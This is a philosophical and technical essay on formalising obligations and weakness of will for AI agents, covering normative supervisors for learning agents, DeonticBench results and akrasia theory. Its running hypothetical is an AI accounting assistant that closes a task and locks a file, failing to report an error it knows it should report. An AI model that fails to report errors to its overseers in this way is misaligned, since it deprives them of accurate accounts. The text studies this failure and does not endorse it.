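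They tested the embedding on the European Union's data protection regulation. A firm must process personal data lawfully and must erase any data it has processed unlawfully. A separate agreement with the customer obliges the firm to keep data that it has processed lawfully. In the test case, the firm has unlawfully processed data about a man called Peter. These rules and facts together have the same structure as Chisholm's paradox.

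In standard deontic logic, Isabelle's tools proved a contradiction within milliseconds. They also proved that the firm ought to erase Peter's data, that it ought not to, and that someone ought to kill Mary, a person who appears nowhere in the rules. When system E replaced standard deontic logic, a model finder showed that the premises are consistent by finding a situation in which they are all true. It also found a situation in which the premises hold and nobody ought to kill Mary.

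The second encoding avoids the absurd result but has the same problem with detachment as Hansson's semantics. It yields an unconditional duty to keep Peter's data, and the programmer can derive the duty to erase them only by including the unlawful processing in the query's condition. None of the three queries that Benzmüller and colleagues ran on system E concerned erasing the data.

Higher-order logic, unlike Hansson's system, is undecidable, so when a prover runs out of time, the formula might be unprovable or just hard to prove. A model finder can often settle the question by producing a counterexample, but Isabelle's model finders search only finite structures. They were no help in a student project on a logic of agency and time, because every model of that logic is infinite.

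A larger case study used LogiKEy to check the philosopher Alan Gewirth's argument that every agent who acts for purposes must accept that all such agents have a right to freedom and well-being. The provers verified the derivation step by step and exposed some minor gaps, which the researchers repaired. The conclusion follows from Gewirth's premises as the researchers formalised them, though critics of those premises can still reject it.

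In both studies, people used a logic to answer questions, and no machine acted on the answers. Benzmüller and colleagues propose having such a reasoner assess each action an AI planner suggests before it is carried out.

### A supervisor for a learning agent

A group at TU Wien and the Australian research agency CSIRO built such a system and measured its behavior. In Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues' *A Normative Supervisor for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, the agent plays Pac-Man, an arcade game in which the player moves through a maze eating food pellets and avoiding two ghosts. Eating a "power pellet" scares the ghosts for a while, and Pac-Man can then eat them for 200 points each. The researchers added a norm from earlier work that forbids eating ghosts, and called the result "vegan" Pac-Man.

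The agent learned to play by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and adjusts to the rewards it receives. It ended up with an estimate, for each situation and each move, of the total score to expect. Left alone, it takes the move with the highest estimate. The supervisor intervenes before each move:

1. It receives the positions of Pac-Man and the ghosts, whether the ghosts are scared, and the moves available.
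2. It translates these facts and the norms into defeasible deontic logic, which ranks default rules much as Horty's framework does.
3. A theorem prover called SPINdle works out which moves the norms forbid.
4. The supervisor removes those moves, and the agent picks the one with the highest estimate from the rest.

Step 2 takes the most work. The norm refers to eating, but the agent's only actions are moving north, south, east or west and stopping. The researchers therefore added "constitutive" norms, under which one thing counts as another. For example, if a scared ghost is within reach of the square to the north, moving north counts as eating it. The accounting assistant would need a rule that closing the task at 11:50 counts as failing to report by noon, because closing it locks the file.

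When every available move breaks a norm, the supervisor scores each move by the number of norms applied minus the number defeated, and lets the agent choose among the highest-scoring moves. The researchers credit the idea to Kumārila, a seventh-century Indian philosopher who discussed conflicts between commands in the Vedas. The method weighs all rules equally, so a serious prohibition counts for no more than a trivial one, and a duty that the programmer writes as three rules can count three times.

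*Enforcing ethical goals over reinforcement-learning policies* (Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues, 2022) repeated the vegan test with ten times as many games. The table gives results from both papers for an agent that had learned to hunt scared ghosts.

| Norms in force | Games | Won | Average score | Blue / orange ghosts eaten per game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 87% | 1503.5 | 0.89 / 0.81 |
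| Eat no ghosts | 100 | 92% | 1211.7 | 0 / 0 |
| Eat no blue ghosts | 100 | 94% | 1413.8 | 0.01 / 0.79 |
| Eat no blue ghosts, avoid danger spots | 100 | 87% | 1336.2 | 0 / 0.88 |
| None | 1,000 | 90.9% | 1607.6 | 0.87 / 0.87 |
| Eat no ghosts | 1,000 | 90.7% | 1209.9 | 0.023 / 0.02 |

The perfect record over 100 games did not continue in the longer test of 1,000. In that test, the supervisor cut the number of ghosts eaten from about 1,740 to about 43, with almost no change in the share of games won. Most of the lost points were for eating ghosts.

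The supervisor logs each violation, and the logs helped explain how violations arise. In some cases, Pac-Man is trapped between two scared ghosts and has to eat one of them. In others, he reaches a power pellet and a ghost in the same move. The ghost is not yet scared when the supervisor checks, so no rule applies. Neufeld and colleagues compare this to an agent that acts wrongly because it cannot recognise the act as wrong, which is ignorance rather than weakness. For the version that protects only blue ghosts, they used the logs to identify four dangerous places in the maze and added a norm against entering them. In the next 100 games, Pac-Man ate no blue ghosts.

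By the functional standard, this improves on an auditor's formulas because the derived prohibitions control what the agent does. But they describe only the supervisor. The player's learned estimates still favour eating ghosts, and nothing in them corresponds to a judgement that eating ghosts is wrong. The combined system can't be weak-willed either, because the supervisor enforces the prohibition whenever there is a permitted move.

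### What temporal constraints leave out

Other engineers use linear temporal logic, a language for describing sequences of events with operators such as "always" and "eventually", to stop learning agents from acting unsafely. In a method called shielding, they specify which sequences are safe and compute in advance a filter that blocks moves that would break from them. Neufeld and colleagues chose deontic logic partly because, they write, linear temporal logic cannot handle obligations that arise from a violation and compensate for it. They cite a 2015 paper by Guido Governatori, one of the group, to support this claim.

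The accounting assistant shows the difficulty. If its constraint is "report by noon, and if not, report late", the second half has no effect, because any sequence that satisfies the first half never triggers it. If the constraint is instead "report by noon or report late", a late report satisfies it as fully as a punctual one, so there is no violation to record. A bare constraint sorts sequences only into acceptable and unacceptable, but a duty to make amends needs at least three grades, which here are reporting on time, reporting late and not reporting at all.

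This limitation comes more from how engineers use the formulas than from temporal logic itself. Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan (2024), in *Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts*, use a version of the same logic for finite sequences, but they train the agent to minimise penalties for violations. They report that this handles contrary-to-duty obligations, exceptions and deadlines. For example, the penalty for submitting a report late can be larger than for submitting it on time but smaller than for not submitting it at all.

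### Deriving duties from a moral theory

People wrote the norms by hand in both LogiKEy's data protection case and Pac-Man. Olson (2026), in *Formalizing Kantian Ethics*, aims instead to have the machine derive norms from a moral procedure, Kant's Formula of the Universal Law. The formula requires agents to act only on a maxim that they can at the same time will as a universal law. A maxim has the form "I will do this action for that purpose". Olson calls the formal system the Formula of the Universal Law Logic.

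Philosophers disagree about what goes wrong when an agent cannot will a maxim universally. Olson follows Onora O'Neill and Christine Korsgaard, who hold that a maxim fails if the action would no longer achieve its purpose once everyone with that purpose acted the same way. To test a maxim, the agent wills that everyone act on it, wills the maxim itself in that same world, and checks for a contradiction.

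For example, Karli considers getting travel money by falsely promising Jan that she will repay a loan. Olson supplies three background facts: someone else also wills to have travel money, a promise brings in money only if the other person believes it, and people believe such promises only if nobody makes false ones. If everyone who wills to have travel money makes a false promise, nobody believes promises, so Karli's promise won't get her the money. But in willing her maxim, Karli also wills that her promise will get her the money. This contradiction makes the maxim impermissible.

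By similar reasoning, Olson derives that Karli may not murder a rival for a job or refuse all help to others in order to have more leisure. None of the background facts contains a moral term. The logic also distinguishes actions by purpose, so a surgeon who cuts a willing patient to save their life passes the test.

But the result depends heavily on the background facts. The third fact, read literally, implies that one false promise anywhere destroys all trust in promises. Olson acknowledges that promising survives occasional abuse and that "all" and "some" cannot express this. The result also depends on how someone describes the action. If "Karli murders Jan" is rewritten as "Karli destroys a collection of cells", the maxim may pass. Choosing the right description probably requires the moral judgement that the system was meant to replace.

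### Is there room for a weak will?

Two of Olson's rules concern consistency. An agent that wills something does not also will its opposite, so Wills c implies ¬Wills ¬c. It also wills whatever follows from what it wills, so if c implies d, then Wills c implies Wills d. Suppose the accounting assistant counts as an agent with a will, and that it closes its task (c) in order to clear its list (g), which Olson writes as For(c, g). Could it also will not to close the task?

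| Line | Formula | Justification |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | For(c, g) | premise |
| 2 | c | line 1: acting for a purpose includes acting |
| 3 | Wills g | line 1: it also includes willing the purpose |
| 4 | g → c | line 2, because c is true |
| 5 | Wills g → Wills c | line 4 and closure under entailment |
| 6 | Wills c | lines 3 and 5 |
| 7 | ¬Wills ¬c | line 6 and the consistency rule |

As written, the rules exclude an agent that does something for a purpose while willing not to do it. Line 5 can be challenged because g doesn't logically entail c; the conditional is true only because the assistant in fact closes the task. Olson's formal rule allows this step, and the proofs about Karli also apply the rule to background facts. But by the same step, anyone who wills anything would also will every fact, including today's weather, so the rule needs narrowing.

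If it covered only logical consequences, the derivation would stop at line 4. But the conflict would return if we assume that an agent acting on a maxim also wills that maxim, which is how Olson's test represents the agent in its second step. Willing the maxim logically implies willing the act, and the consistency rule then produces the conflict.

In this logic, an agent can act on an impermissible maxim without contradiction, because the contradiction arises only in the imagined world where everyone acts on it. Describing moral weakness would require an operator for the agent's judgement, which Olson's language lacks. The formula "the assistant judges that closing the task is impermissible" could then hold alongside For(c, g) without violating the rules about willing.

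It is unclear whether a Kantian can accept that addition. Olson describes the will as the mind in its practical state, the faculty that deliberates and decides. If judging that one ought not to close the task is a way of willing not to close it, the derivation above rules out strict akrasia. If judging is separate from willing, strict akrasia is possible, but only as a conflict between judgement and will.

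Olson assumes throughout that agents are rational, which excludes failed attempts as well as weakness. In this logic, acting for a purpose implies that the act causes the purpose, and that if the act occurs, so does its result. If the assistant closes the task to clear its list, but the program crashes and the task stays on the list, the logic cannot represent the assistant as having acted for that purpose.

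### Language models as translators

All these systems depend on someone translating rules and facts into formulas. Language models could do this work, and *DeonticBench* (Dou, Brena and colleagues, 2026) tests how well they do it. Its 6,232 tasks cover United States federal taxes, airline baggage fees, immigration appeals and state housing law, and each task supplies the rules it needs. A model can answer directly, or it can translate the rules and the case into Prolog, a logic programming language, and let a solver compute the answer.

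The researchers tested eight general-purpose models from 2025 on subsets of especially hard cases. The first two rows in the table below give accuracy. The others give macro-F1, a score out of 100 that weights both possible answers equally, so a model that always gives the same answer scores badly.

| Domain | Hard cases | Best score | Model and method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax owed | 35 | 44.4 | o3, Prolog without worked examples |
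| Baggage fees | 80 | 90.8 | o3, Prolog with worked examples |
| Whether a claim follows from tax law | 30 | 70.0 | Claude Sonnet 4.5, direct answer |
| Immigration appeals | 28 | 71.5 | GPT-5.1, direct answer |
| Housing law | 78 | 46.8 | GPT-5.1, Prolog with worked examples |

The scores are rough. The 95% interval for the best tax result runs from about 29 to 60, and small changes in method had large effects. Adding worked examples cut o3's score on tax owed from 44.4 to 15.2 but raised its score on baggage fees from 18.5 to 90.8. Newer models may do better, and the cases were selected for difficulty, so the figures do not estimate how often a current model would err on an ordinary tax return.

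Dou and colleagues examined the hard cases that GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and o3 failed on every attempt. In housing law, more than 93% of the failures came from applying the wrong rule. In tax calculations, the most common error was using the right rule but encoding the facts wrongly, such as a person's filing status. This accounted for 42% to 52% of failures, depending on the prompt. Most baggage-fee failures involved arithmetic or thresholds. Programming bugs were a substantial cause of failure only in immigration appeals.

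Many of the faulty programs ran without errors and returned a wrong answer. The solver guarantees that the answer follows from the program, but it doesn't check whether the program matches the law. Prolog did make failures easier to notice, because models using it more often produced no usable answer, whereas models answering directly more often gave a wrong one. Training helped more on some tasks than on others. After three kinds of training, a smaller model, Qwen2.5-32B, rose from 15.9% to 60.4% on baggage fees with worked examples, but stayed below 10% on tax owed.

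Ordinary Prolog has no obligation operator, so these results concern applying rules to cases. They do not show whether a model would translate "if the assistant does not report, it ought not to mark the error as reported" as O(¬m/¬r) or as one of the formulas that lead to Chisholm's contradiction.

### Must it be possible to break an obligation?

Suppose the firm's engineers disable the assistant's close command until a report has gone out, so that the assistant cannot close the task first. Some philosophers and logicians would say that it no longer has an obligation to report before closing, only a mechanism that makes it do so.

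In the early 1990s, Andrew Jones and Marek Sergot argued that the designer of a computer system needs deontic logic when the specification has to allow for a gap between what ought to happen and what does happen. If the designer can make violation impossible, the specification can simply state that no task closes without a report, and adding "ought" would not change what the machine does. Their argument is about what a designer needs to represent, so it doesn't imply that the firm's rule has lapsed.

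Kant held that the word "ought" is out of place for a holy will, such as God's, because such a will by its nature wills only what the moral law requires. Imperatives are for beings like humans, whose inclinations may conflict with the law. Kant thought the moral law still holds for a holy will, but not in the form of a command.

Douglas Lavin's "Practical Reason and the Possibility of Error" (2004) examines the general principle that an agent is subject to a norm only if it can go wrong with respect to that norm. Lavin distinguishes a weak reading, on which some course of action must count as a violation, from a stronger one, on which the agent must be able to violate the norm. The weak reading is hard to deny, since a norm that nothing could violate would require nothing. Lavin doubts that there are good grounds for the stronger one.

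The modified assistant passes the weak test, because closing the task without a report would still be a violation if it happened. It fails the strong test while the lock works, but that seems a poor reason to say the obligation has gone. If the lock broke and the task closed early, an auditor would want to record a breach of a rule that had been in force all along. The strong reading is more plausible as a condition on blame, credit and temptation. An assistant that cannot close the task early deserves no praise for leaving it open, and it cannot be weak-willed about it.

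Engineers can reply that they want reliable conformity, whatever philosophers call it. Neufeld and colleagues' supervisor modifies the behaviour of "artificial amoral agents" so that they act as a moral agent might in certain contexts, and they say explicitly that it is not a design for an artificial moral agent. The engineers' reply is a good one for a firm that needs its errors reported or a hospital that needs its robots not to harm patients.

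Building obligations into machines does not make deontic logic unnecessary, because the machines don't always conform. Pac-Man still ate some ghosts because every move open to him was forbidden. A rule that only forbids actions gives no guidance in that situation, so the supervisor has to compare violations. The assistant's engineers would face the same problem if the mail server were down until one o'clock. The lock could keep the task open, but it couldn't get the report out by noon, and someone would still need to have specified what the assistant ought to do next.

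## Why is it hard to say without contradiction that someone acts against their own judgement?

Standard deontic logic allows for unmet obligations, but moral weakness also requires the agent to judge, while it acts, that it ought to be doing something else. Some ordinary beliefs about judgement and action seem to make that impossible. Donald Davidson brought them together in his 1970 paper "How Is Weakness of the Will Possible?" as three claims that he thought were all true, though they look inconsistent. Going by the account in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, with a and b standing for two actions, the claims are:

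- P1: If an agent wants to do a more than b, and believes it is free to do either, then it will intentionally do a if it does either of them intentionally.
- P2: If an agent judges that it would be better to do a than b, then it wants to do a more than b.
- P3: There are incontinent actions, which go against what the agent judges better, all things considered.

Suppose the accounting assistant acts against its own judgement at 11:50. Let J(r > c) mean that it judges reporting better than closing the task, W(r > c) that it wants to report more than it wants to close the task, and "Does c" that it closes the task intentionally.

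| Line | Formula | Justification |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | J(r > c) | the assistant judges reporting better |
| 2 | Free(r, c) | it believes it is free to do either |
| 3 | Does c | it closes the task intentionally |
| 4 | W(r > c) | line 1 and P2 |
| 5 | (Does r ∨ Does c) → Does r | lines 2 and 4 and P1 |
| 6 | Does r | lines 3 and 5 |
| 7 | ¬(Does r ∧ Does c) | closing the task rules out a report by noon |

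Lines 3 and 6 contradict line 7. Line 7 is needed because without it the assistant would both report and close the task. Given line 7, P1 and P2 imply that if an agent judges reporting better and thinks it is free to report, it will not intentionally close the task instead.

Each of the three claims is hard to give up. If P1 is false, it is unclear what it means to want one thing "more" than another. If P2 is false, judging an act best might have no particular connection with doing it. Michael Bratman, one of Davidson's critics, points out that working out what is best would then matter to an agent's decisions only if the agent happened to care about it, as with working out what is chic. Davidson conceded that nobody can prove P3, the claim that incontinent actions exist, but he was certain that they do. Tappolet adds that we hold people responsible for such actions, which suggests that we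 regard the actions as free.

### Davidson's solution

Davidson kept all three claims by distinguishing two judgements that sound alike. The first, "reporting is better than closing", is unconditional. The second, "all things considered, reporting is better than closing", compares the two acts in light of a body of reasons. Let e stand for everything the assistant counts as relevant, such as the firm's rule, the manager's need for correct figures and the appeal of a clear task list. The all-things-considered judgement is J(r > c / e), or "in light of e, reporting is better".

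The slash works much as it does in Hansson's conditional obligations. O ¬m does not follow from O(¬m/¬r) just because ¬r is true, and likewise J(r > c) does not follow from J(r > c / e) just because the reasons in e are real. The Stanford entry gives the example of a detective who thinks all the evidence so far points to Colonel Mustard but has not concluded that Mustard is guilty, because he may want more evidence.

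Davidson's definition of incontinence mentions only the conditional judgement, while P2 is about the unconditional one. Line 1 of the derivation should therefore read J(r > c / e), so line 4 no longer follows from P2. On Tappolet's reading, the assistant then judges unconditionally that closing is better. Li (2014) explains in *DAVIDSON ON ACTIONS* that the weak agent draws this judgement from a competing partial reason, which here might be "closing would clear the list". J(r > c / e) and J(c > r) are logically compatible, and P1 and P2 now imply that the assistant will close the task.

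The weak agent is still irrational on this account. Davidson proposed a "principle of continence", under which agents should "perform the action judged best on the basis of all available relevant reasons". The assistant breaks this principle without contradicting itself. It has a reason to close the task but, by its own judgement, no adequate reason to close it *rather than* report.

### Acting against an unconditional judgement

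Bratman's counterexample is Sam, who is drinking wine late at night although he needs a clear head in the morning. A friend asks how he can think it best to drink, given his reasons for abstaining. Sam replies, "I think it would be best to abstain. Still, I'm drinking."

Sam drinks even though he has apparently reached the unconditional judgement that abstaining is better. He does not seem to be waiting for more evidence. Davidson's principles rule out such a case as firmly as they appeared to rule out all incontinence, so Davidson has to say that Sam, whatever he tells his friend, has not really made the unconditional judgement. According to the Stanford entry, most later philosophers think Davidson therefore failed to show how weakness of will is possible.

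If the unconditional judgement is whatever the act expresses, as a defender of Davidson could insist, then the formula J(c > r) adds nothing to "Does c", because an auditor would write it down for any intentional act of closing, weak or not. To meet the functional standard, the engineers would have to find two separate states in the assistant, one that sums up the reasons and another that determines what it does. Some programs may be built that way, but if this one is not, Davidson's formulas are consistent but do not describe anything in it.

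The other response to Sam is to give up P2. Alfred Mele holds that a desire's strength can differ from how much the agent values its object, for example because a nearby reward makes the desire stronger. Sam then wants the wine more while judging it worse. Critics reply that if the mismatch is so great that the agent is horrified by what it is doing, the act may no longer be free, in which case Mele has described compulsion.

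### Socrates and Hare: no such acts in the full sense

Socrates rejected P3, at least where the agent has knowledge. On Thero's reading, Socrates thought that true knowledge never falters, but that mere belief, even if true and strongly held, can give way when the time comes to act.

R. M. Hare reached a similar position in 1952 by an argument about what "ought" means:

1. The function of "I ought to report" is to guide conduct, so it must imply an answer to the question "What shall I do?"
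2. No description of the world answers that question. Only a command to oneself does, such as "Let me report."
3. Anyone who sincerely accepts the judgement therefore accepts the command.
4. To accept a command to oneself sincerely, when the moment has come and one is able to obey, is to obey it.

It follows that if an assistant could have reported but did not, it never judged in the full sense that it ought to. Hare explained apparent counterexamples in two ways. Some agents are psychologically unable to do otherwise, as he thought Medea was when her passions gripped her. Others use "ought" as if in inverted commas, to mean only what most people would say they ought to do. The second explanation could apply to software. If the assistant logs "I ought to report this", the entry may mean only that the firm's accountants would say it ought to.

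But the two explanations do not seem to cover every case. Austin's diner, who calmly takes two portions, is neither overpowered nor obviously insincere. The argument looks weakest at step 1. A brake that sometimes fails still has the function of stopping a car, and a judgement might likewise have the function of guiding conduct without guiding it every time. Philosophers who share Hare's general approach, on which moral judgements are not ordinary beliefs, have tried to leave room for such failures. Toppinen (2017) argues that they must explain both how akrasia is possible and why it is irrational, and he finds the attempts by Allan Gibbard and Michael Ridge unsatisfactory.

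### Aristotle and Augustine: what happens to the judgement

Aristotle accepted that people act against what they know, and explained that the knowledge is not active at the time. He described practical reasoning as a syllogism that ends in an action. The assistant's syllogism would be "errors ought to be reported; this is an error", followed by a report. A rival syllogism would be "finished tasks ought to be closed; this task is finished", followed by closing the task. On Thero's account of Aristotle, something interrupts the sequence that leads to the right act, and the rival sequence runs to its end instead.

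Aquinas adopted this outline but placed the blame earlier. As the desire grows, it leaves the agent little attention for the right act. By the time it acts, the agent may hardly be able to resist, but it is at fault for not checking the desire while it could.

In the *Confessions*, Augustine recalls stealing pears from a neighbour's tree as a boy. He says he enjoyed the theft because it was wicked, so he must have known this as he stole. His judgement was intact, and he blamed his will, which he thought sin had corrupted. In Davidson's terms, this denies P2, because Augustine wanted to steal more than he wanted to refrain, even though he judged stealing to be worse.

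Thero uses these cases to define two kinds of akrasia, which he calls "Greek" and "Augustinian". In both, the agent believes beforehand that it ought to do the right act, and it desires a faulty one. The two kinds differ in his remaining conditions.

| | Greek akrasia | Augustinian akrasia |
|---|---|---|
| Conflict between the acts | Doing the faulty act rules out the right one | When it acts, the agent believes that the faulty act rules out the right one |
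| Effect of the desire at the moment of action | It makes the agent believe that the right act is not obligatory after all, or that it can do both, or it shuts off access to the belief about what the agent ought to do | It overrides the desire to do the right act |
| Outcome | The agent does the faulty act | The agent wills the faulty act |

If the assistant's case is Greek, then by 11:50 it has decided that no report is due, or thinks it can close the task and still report by noon, or has lost access to the rule about errors. If the case is Augustinian, the assistant is aware of the rule and knows that closing the task will lock the file, but closes it anyway. The accounts therefore make different factual claims about what the assistant believes at 11:50. A description that mentions only its judgement at nine o'clock and its act at 11:50 is consistent with all of these possibilities.

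Thero says that every akratic act is of exactly one of these kinds, but his numbered conditions do not quite guarantee that. The Augustinian list requires only that the agent held the belief about its duty *before* acting. Thero states that the agent still holds it only in the surrounding text. If the assistant's desire has led it to stop believing it has the duty, but it still feels some pull towards reporting, it could satisfy both lists at once. Anyone who formalises the Augustinian kind therefore has to add B O r at 11:50 as a separate condition.

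A case can also be of neither kind. Suppose the assistant's memory fills up at 11:30 and drops the rule about errors, and the assistant then closes the task because it wants to. This satisfies Thero's general definition of akrasia, which requires only an earlier belief and an act that results from desire. It isn't Greek akrasia, because the desire did not cause the loss of the belief, and it isn't Augustinian, because the assistant no longer holds the belief. People forget too, but such lapses are probably more common in programs with limited working memory.

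Tappolet sets out Gary Watson's objection to the Augustinian account, which is that it is hard to explain why the agent did not resist. If it chose not to, it seems to have changed its mind about what was best. If it misjudged the effort needed, it made a mistake, which is a different fault from weakness. If it could not have made the effort, it was not free. Michael Smith answers that a weak agent has the capacity to bring its desires into line with its judgement but fails to use it, whereas a compulsive agent lacks that capacity. This leaves open why the weak agent failed to use it on this occasion. For a program, the answer may at least be traceable, since engineers can rerun the assistant with slightly different inputs and see whether it reports.

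### Holton: weakness as a broken resolution

Holton (2003), in *How Is Strength of Will Possible?*, doubts that people would call every conflict between judgement and act weakness of will. He imagines a man who is convinced by every argument for giving up meat but keeps eating it. If the man has repeatedly vowed to stop and gives in each time, we would call him weak-willed. If he cheerfully admits that he is inconsistent and has never intended to stop, there is something odd and even culpable about him, but Holton does not think we would call him weak-willed.

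The second man has no resolution, which in Holton's sense is an intention that an agent forms partly to hold out against desires it expects to have later. Such desires are common, since preferences often reverse when a temptation is near. An agent shows weakness of will when it unreasonably revises a resolution in response to the desires the resolution was meant to defeat. Someone who resolves to go two days without water, just to see what it feels like, and drinks after one day is not weak-willed, because the revision is reasonable and carrying on would have been stubborn.

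Suppose the assistant resolves at nine to report, because it expects to be drawn towards closing the task. If it drops the resolution at 11:50 to clear its list, it is weak on Holton's account, whether or not it still judges that it ought to report. If it drops the resolution because it has concluded that the bank will reverse the duplicate, it is not weak. But if the desire to close the task produced that belief, Holton would still call the assistant weak, and Thero would class its act as Greek akrasia.

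Holton later withdrew the claim that his account captures the ordinary notion. *What in the world is weakness of will?* (Holton and May, 2010) reports experiments on how people apply the phrase. People were more inclined to speak of weakness of will when someone acted against their own judgement or broke a resolution, but neither was enough on its own, and the moral character of the act also affected people's answers. Holton and May conclude that the ordinary notion has core cases with several features, and no simple set of necessary and sufficient conditions. A logic has to define its terms by such conditions, so it can formalise only one of the technical notions, and its designers need to say which one.

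### From "I ought" to "I intend"

A logic for agents needs some link between what an agent judges and what it sets out to do, or its judgements would be idle. The simplest link is a rule that applies to every agent at every moment:

B O r → Intends r

The deontic cognitive event calculus contains a rule under which, for example, an assistant that believes it ought to report also intends to report. Although the rule looks harmless, adopting it settles the dispute between Augustine and the Greeks before anyone has described a case.

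Suppose that at 11:50 the assistant believes it ought to report and intentionally closes the task. By the rule, it intends to report. It also intends to close the task, because it does so intentionally, and it knows that it cannot do both. In *From Oughts to Goals*, Klein and Marra (2020) treat as a basic principle of rationality that an agent's goals must be jointly possible given its beliefs. If the logic applies that principle to intentions, the description is contradictory. An auditor who records an Augustinian case in such a logic can prove anything from it, as with Chisholm's paradox.

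The Greek cases do not lead to a contradiction. If the desire has removed the belief, B O r is false and the rule does not apply. If the assistant wrongly thinks it can close the task and still report by noon, it can have both intentions without breaking the consistency principle.

A designer can allow for other views by weakening the rule or changing what it connects. In the table, "Req" means "rationality requires that".

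| Link between judgement and action | What it allows at 11:50 | Account |
|---|---|---|
| B O r → Intends r | No contrary intention while the judgement lasts | Socrates |
| (B O r ∧ Able r) → Does r | Failure to report, if the assistant is unable to | Hare |
| (B O r ∧ Active O r) → Intends r | A stored judgement that plays no part in the act | Aristotle |
| J(r > c) → Intends r, with no such rule for J(r > c / e) | Acting against the conditional judgement only | Davidson |
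| Req(B O r → Intends r) | Acting against a judgement that is fully present | Augustine |
| No rule from judgement; a resolution to report that the assistant ought not to revise | Dropping the resolution, with or without the judgement | Holton |

Hare's rule leads all the way to the act, so it is stronger than the others in that respect and weaker only in its exception for inability. The rule for Augustine describes how agents should behave rather than how they do, so the assistant can break it, just as O r can be true when r is false. Augustine would have called the breach a sin rather than a lapse of rationality, but the structure is the same. Davidson's account combines the two approaches. It treats the step from the conditional judgement to the unconditional one as a requirement that agents sometimes break, and the step from the unconditional judgement to action as a law that they cannot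 break.

Philosophers call the requirement "enkrasia", the opposite of akrasia. In the rough version given in Broome's *Enkrasia* (2013), rationality requires you to intend to do what you believe you ought to do. This version needs several restrictions. The belief must be about the agent's own duty, since someone who thinks "I ought to get a punishment" need not plan to be punished. Inheritance also causes trouble, because the assistant should not form an intention to report or delete the ledger. Klein and Marra deal with this by separating basic oughts, which can become goals, from derived oughts, which only state what must be true for the agent to reach its goals.

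They weaken the link for a further reason. Suppose someone believes that she ought to repay ten euros to Ann and ought to take Barbara to the cinema, and cannot afford both. An unrestricted rule would give her two goals that she knows to be incompatible. Their axiom turns a basic ought into a goal unless the opposite is already a derived ought:

¬Derived ¬r → (O r → Goal r)

If repaying Ann takes priority, it becomes a goal. Not going to the cinema is then a derived ought, which blocks the other goal. The exception applies only to conflicting duties, so it does not allow the accounting assistant to be weak. Reporting is the assistant's only relevant duty and can still be done, so the axiom makes it a goal. Under another of Klein and Marra's axioms, every goal comes from a basic ought. The assistant has a desire to close the task but no duty to, so closing it cannot be a goal. This result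 is reasonable for a description of what rationality requires, which is what Klein and Marra set out to give. If the same axioms were used to describe how a given machine behaves, they would rule out the case that the auditor is looking for.

Some philosophers think even the requirement is too strong. Nomy Arpaly's example is Emily, a doctoral student in chemistry who believes she ought to finish her degree. She discounts her growing unhappiness and the signs that the work does not suit her. If she quits on impulse, she acts against her judgement, but Arpaly thinks she acts rationally, because quitting fits the rest of what she believes and wants. Defenders of the requirement reply that Emily's reasoning is still defective if she ignores her conclusion, even if quitting turns out well.

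Philosophers also disagree about where "Req" belongs. In Req(B O r → Intends r), it governs the whole conditional, and an agent can comply either by forming the intention or by giving up the belief. In B O r → Req(Intends r), it governs only the intention, so an agent who has the belief can comply only by forming the intention. O can take the same two positions in the conditional duties of Chisholm's paradox. In Huckleberry Finn's case, if the requirement governs only the intention, rationality requires Huck to intend to hand Jim over for as long as he believes that he should. If it governs the whole conditional, he can instead give up that belief, as most readers hope he will.

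But the freedom that helps Huck also helps the accounting assistant. At 11:50 it could comply by persuading itself that no report is due, and then close the task with a clear record. Alison McIntyre argues that this is usually worse than knowingly giving in, because an agent that knowingly gives in has at least stayed clear about its reasons. Broome, in *Reasons and rationality*, treats enkrasia as only one of many requirements of rationality, so the assistant's change of mind might violate another. A formal system would have to state that requirement too, and would need a record of why the assistant dropped the belief in order to apply it.

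## How has weakness of will been written into a logic for robots?

In 2014, Bringsjord and colleagues defined akrasia, or weakness of will, in the deontic cognitive event calculus and modelled it with a humanoid robot that takes revenge on a prisoner. They were concerned with military robots, since a machine that knows it ought not to execute captured enemies, "but nonetheless slips into a decision to ruthlessly do so", would be dangerous whether or not it felt anything. They chose Augustine's kind of weakness, in which the agent still judges the act wrong while doing it. This kind is hard to formalise because a rule that derives intentions from judgements can make it contradictory, and the calculus contains such a rule.

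### The calculus

The calculus has two layers. The lower layer is the event calculus, which records when acts happen and which states they start or stop. A state continues until something stops it. Suppose the auditor specifies that closing a task locks its file, that the assistant closes the task at 11:50, and that nothing unlocks the file before one o'clock. These statements imply that the file is locked at noon.

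The upper layer adds operators for mental states and obligations. Each published operator takes an agent and times as arguments. The table omits the agent, which is always the assistant here, and uses t for 11:50. As before, r means reporting the error and c means closing the task, while f means "the assistant has found an error". For simplicity, suppose that 11:50 is also the last moment the assistant could report the error.

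| Formula | Reading |
|---|---|
| B(t, r) | at 11:50 the assistant believes that it is reporting |
| K(t, r) | at 11:50 it knows that it is reporting |
| Perceives(t, r) | at 11:50 it perceives that it is reporting |
| D(t, c) | at 11:50 it desires to close the task |
| Intends(t, c) | at 11:50 it intends to close the task |
| O(r/f) | given that it has found an error, it ought to report |

In the calculus, an agent can desire only states and intend only its own acts. The 2014 definition adds a symbol that turns an act into a state, so that a robot can desire to do something.

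A star marks an agent's thoughts about itself as itself. Bello, Licato and Bringsjord explain the need for this in *Constraints on Freely Chosen Action for Moral Robots* with a story from the philosopher John Perry. Perry follows a trail of sugar through a supermarket, thinking that the shopper with the torn bag is making a mess. He has a reason to look in his own trolley only when he thinks "I am making a mess". In the same way, the assistant could believe that "the program handling this account" ought to report, without realising that it is that program.

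Most of the logics described so far explain their operators by possible worlds. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord (2017), in *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect*, explicitly reject that approach for the calculus and define the operators by computations over proofs. A doubtful rule about intention therefore changes what "intends" means in the calculus, as well as adding a false assumption.

Four of the fifteen rules matter most for weakness of will:

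| Rule | From | Infer |
|---|---|---|
| R1 | Perceives(t, r) | K(t, r) |
| R4 | K(t, r) | r |
| R13 | Intends(t, r) | Perceives(t, r) |
| R14 | B(t, f), B(t, O(r/f)) and O(r/f) | K(t, Intends(t, r)) |

R1 (an agent knows what it perceives) and R4 (what an agent knows is true) are uncontroversial. R14 links judgement to intention. It is narrower than the simple rule B O r → Intends r because it also requires that the obligation be real and that the agent believe the obligation's condition holds. R13 is probably meant to express that agents are aware of what they do intentionally.

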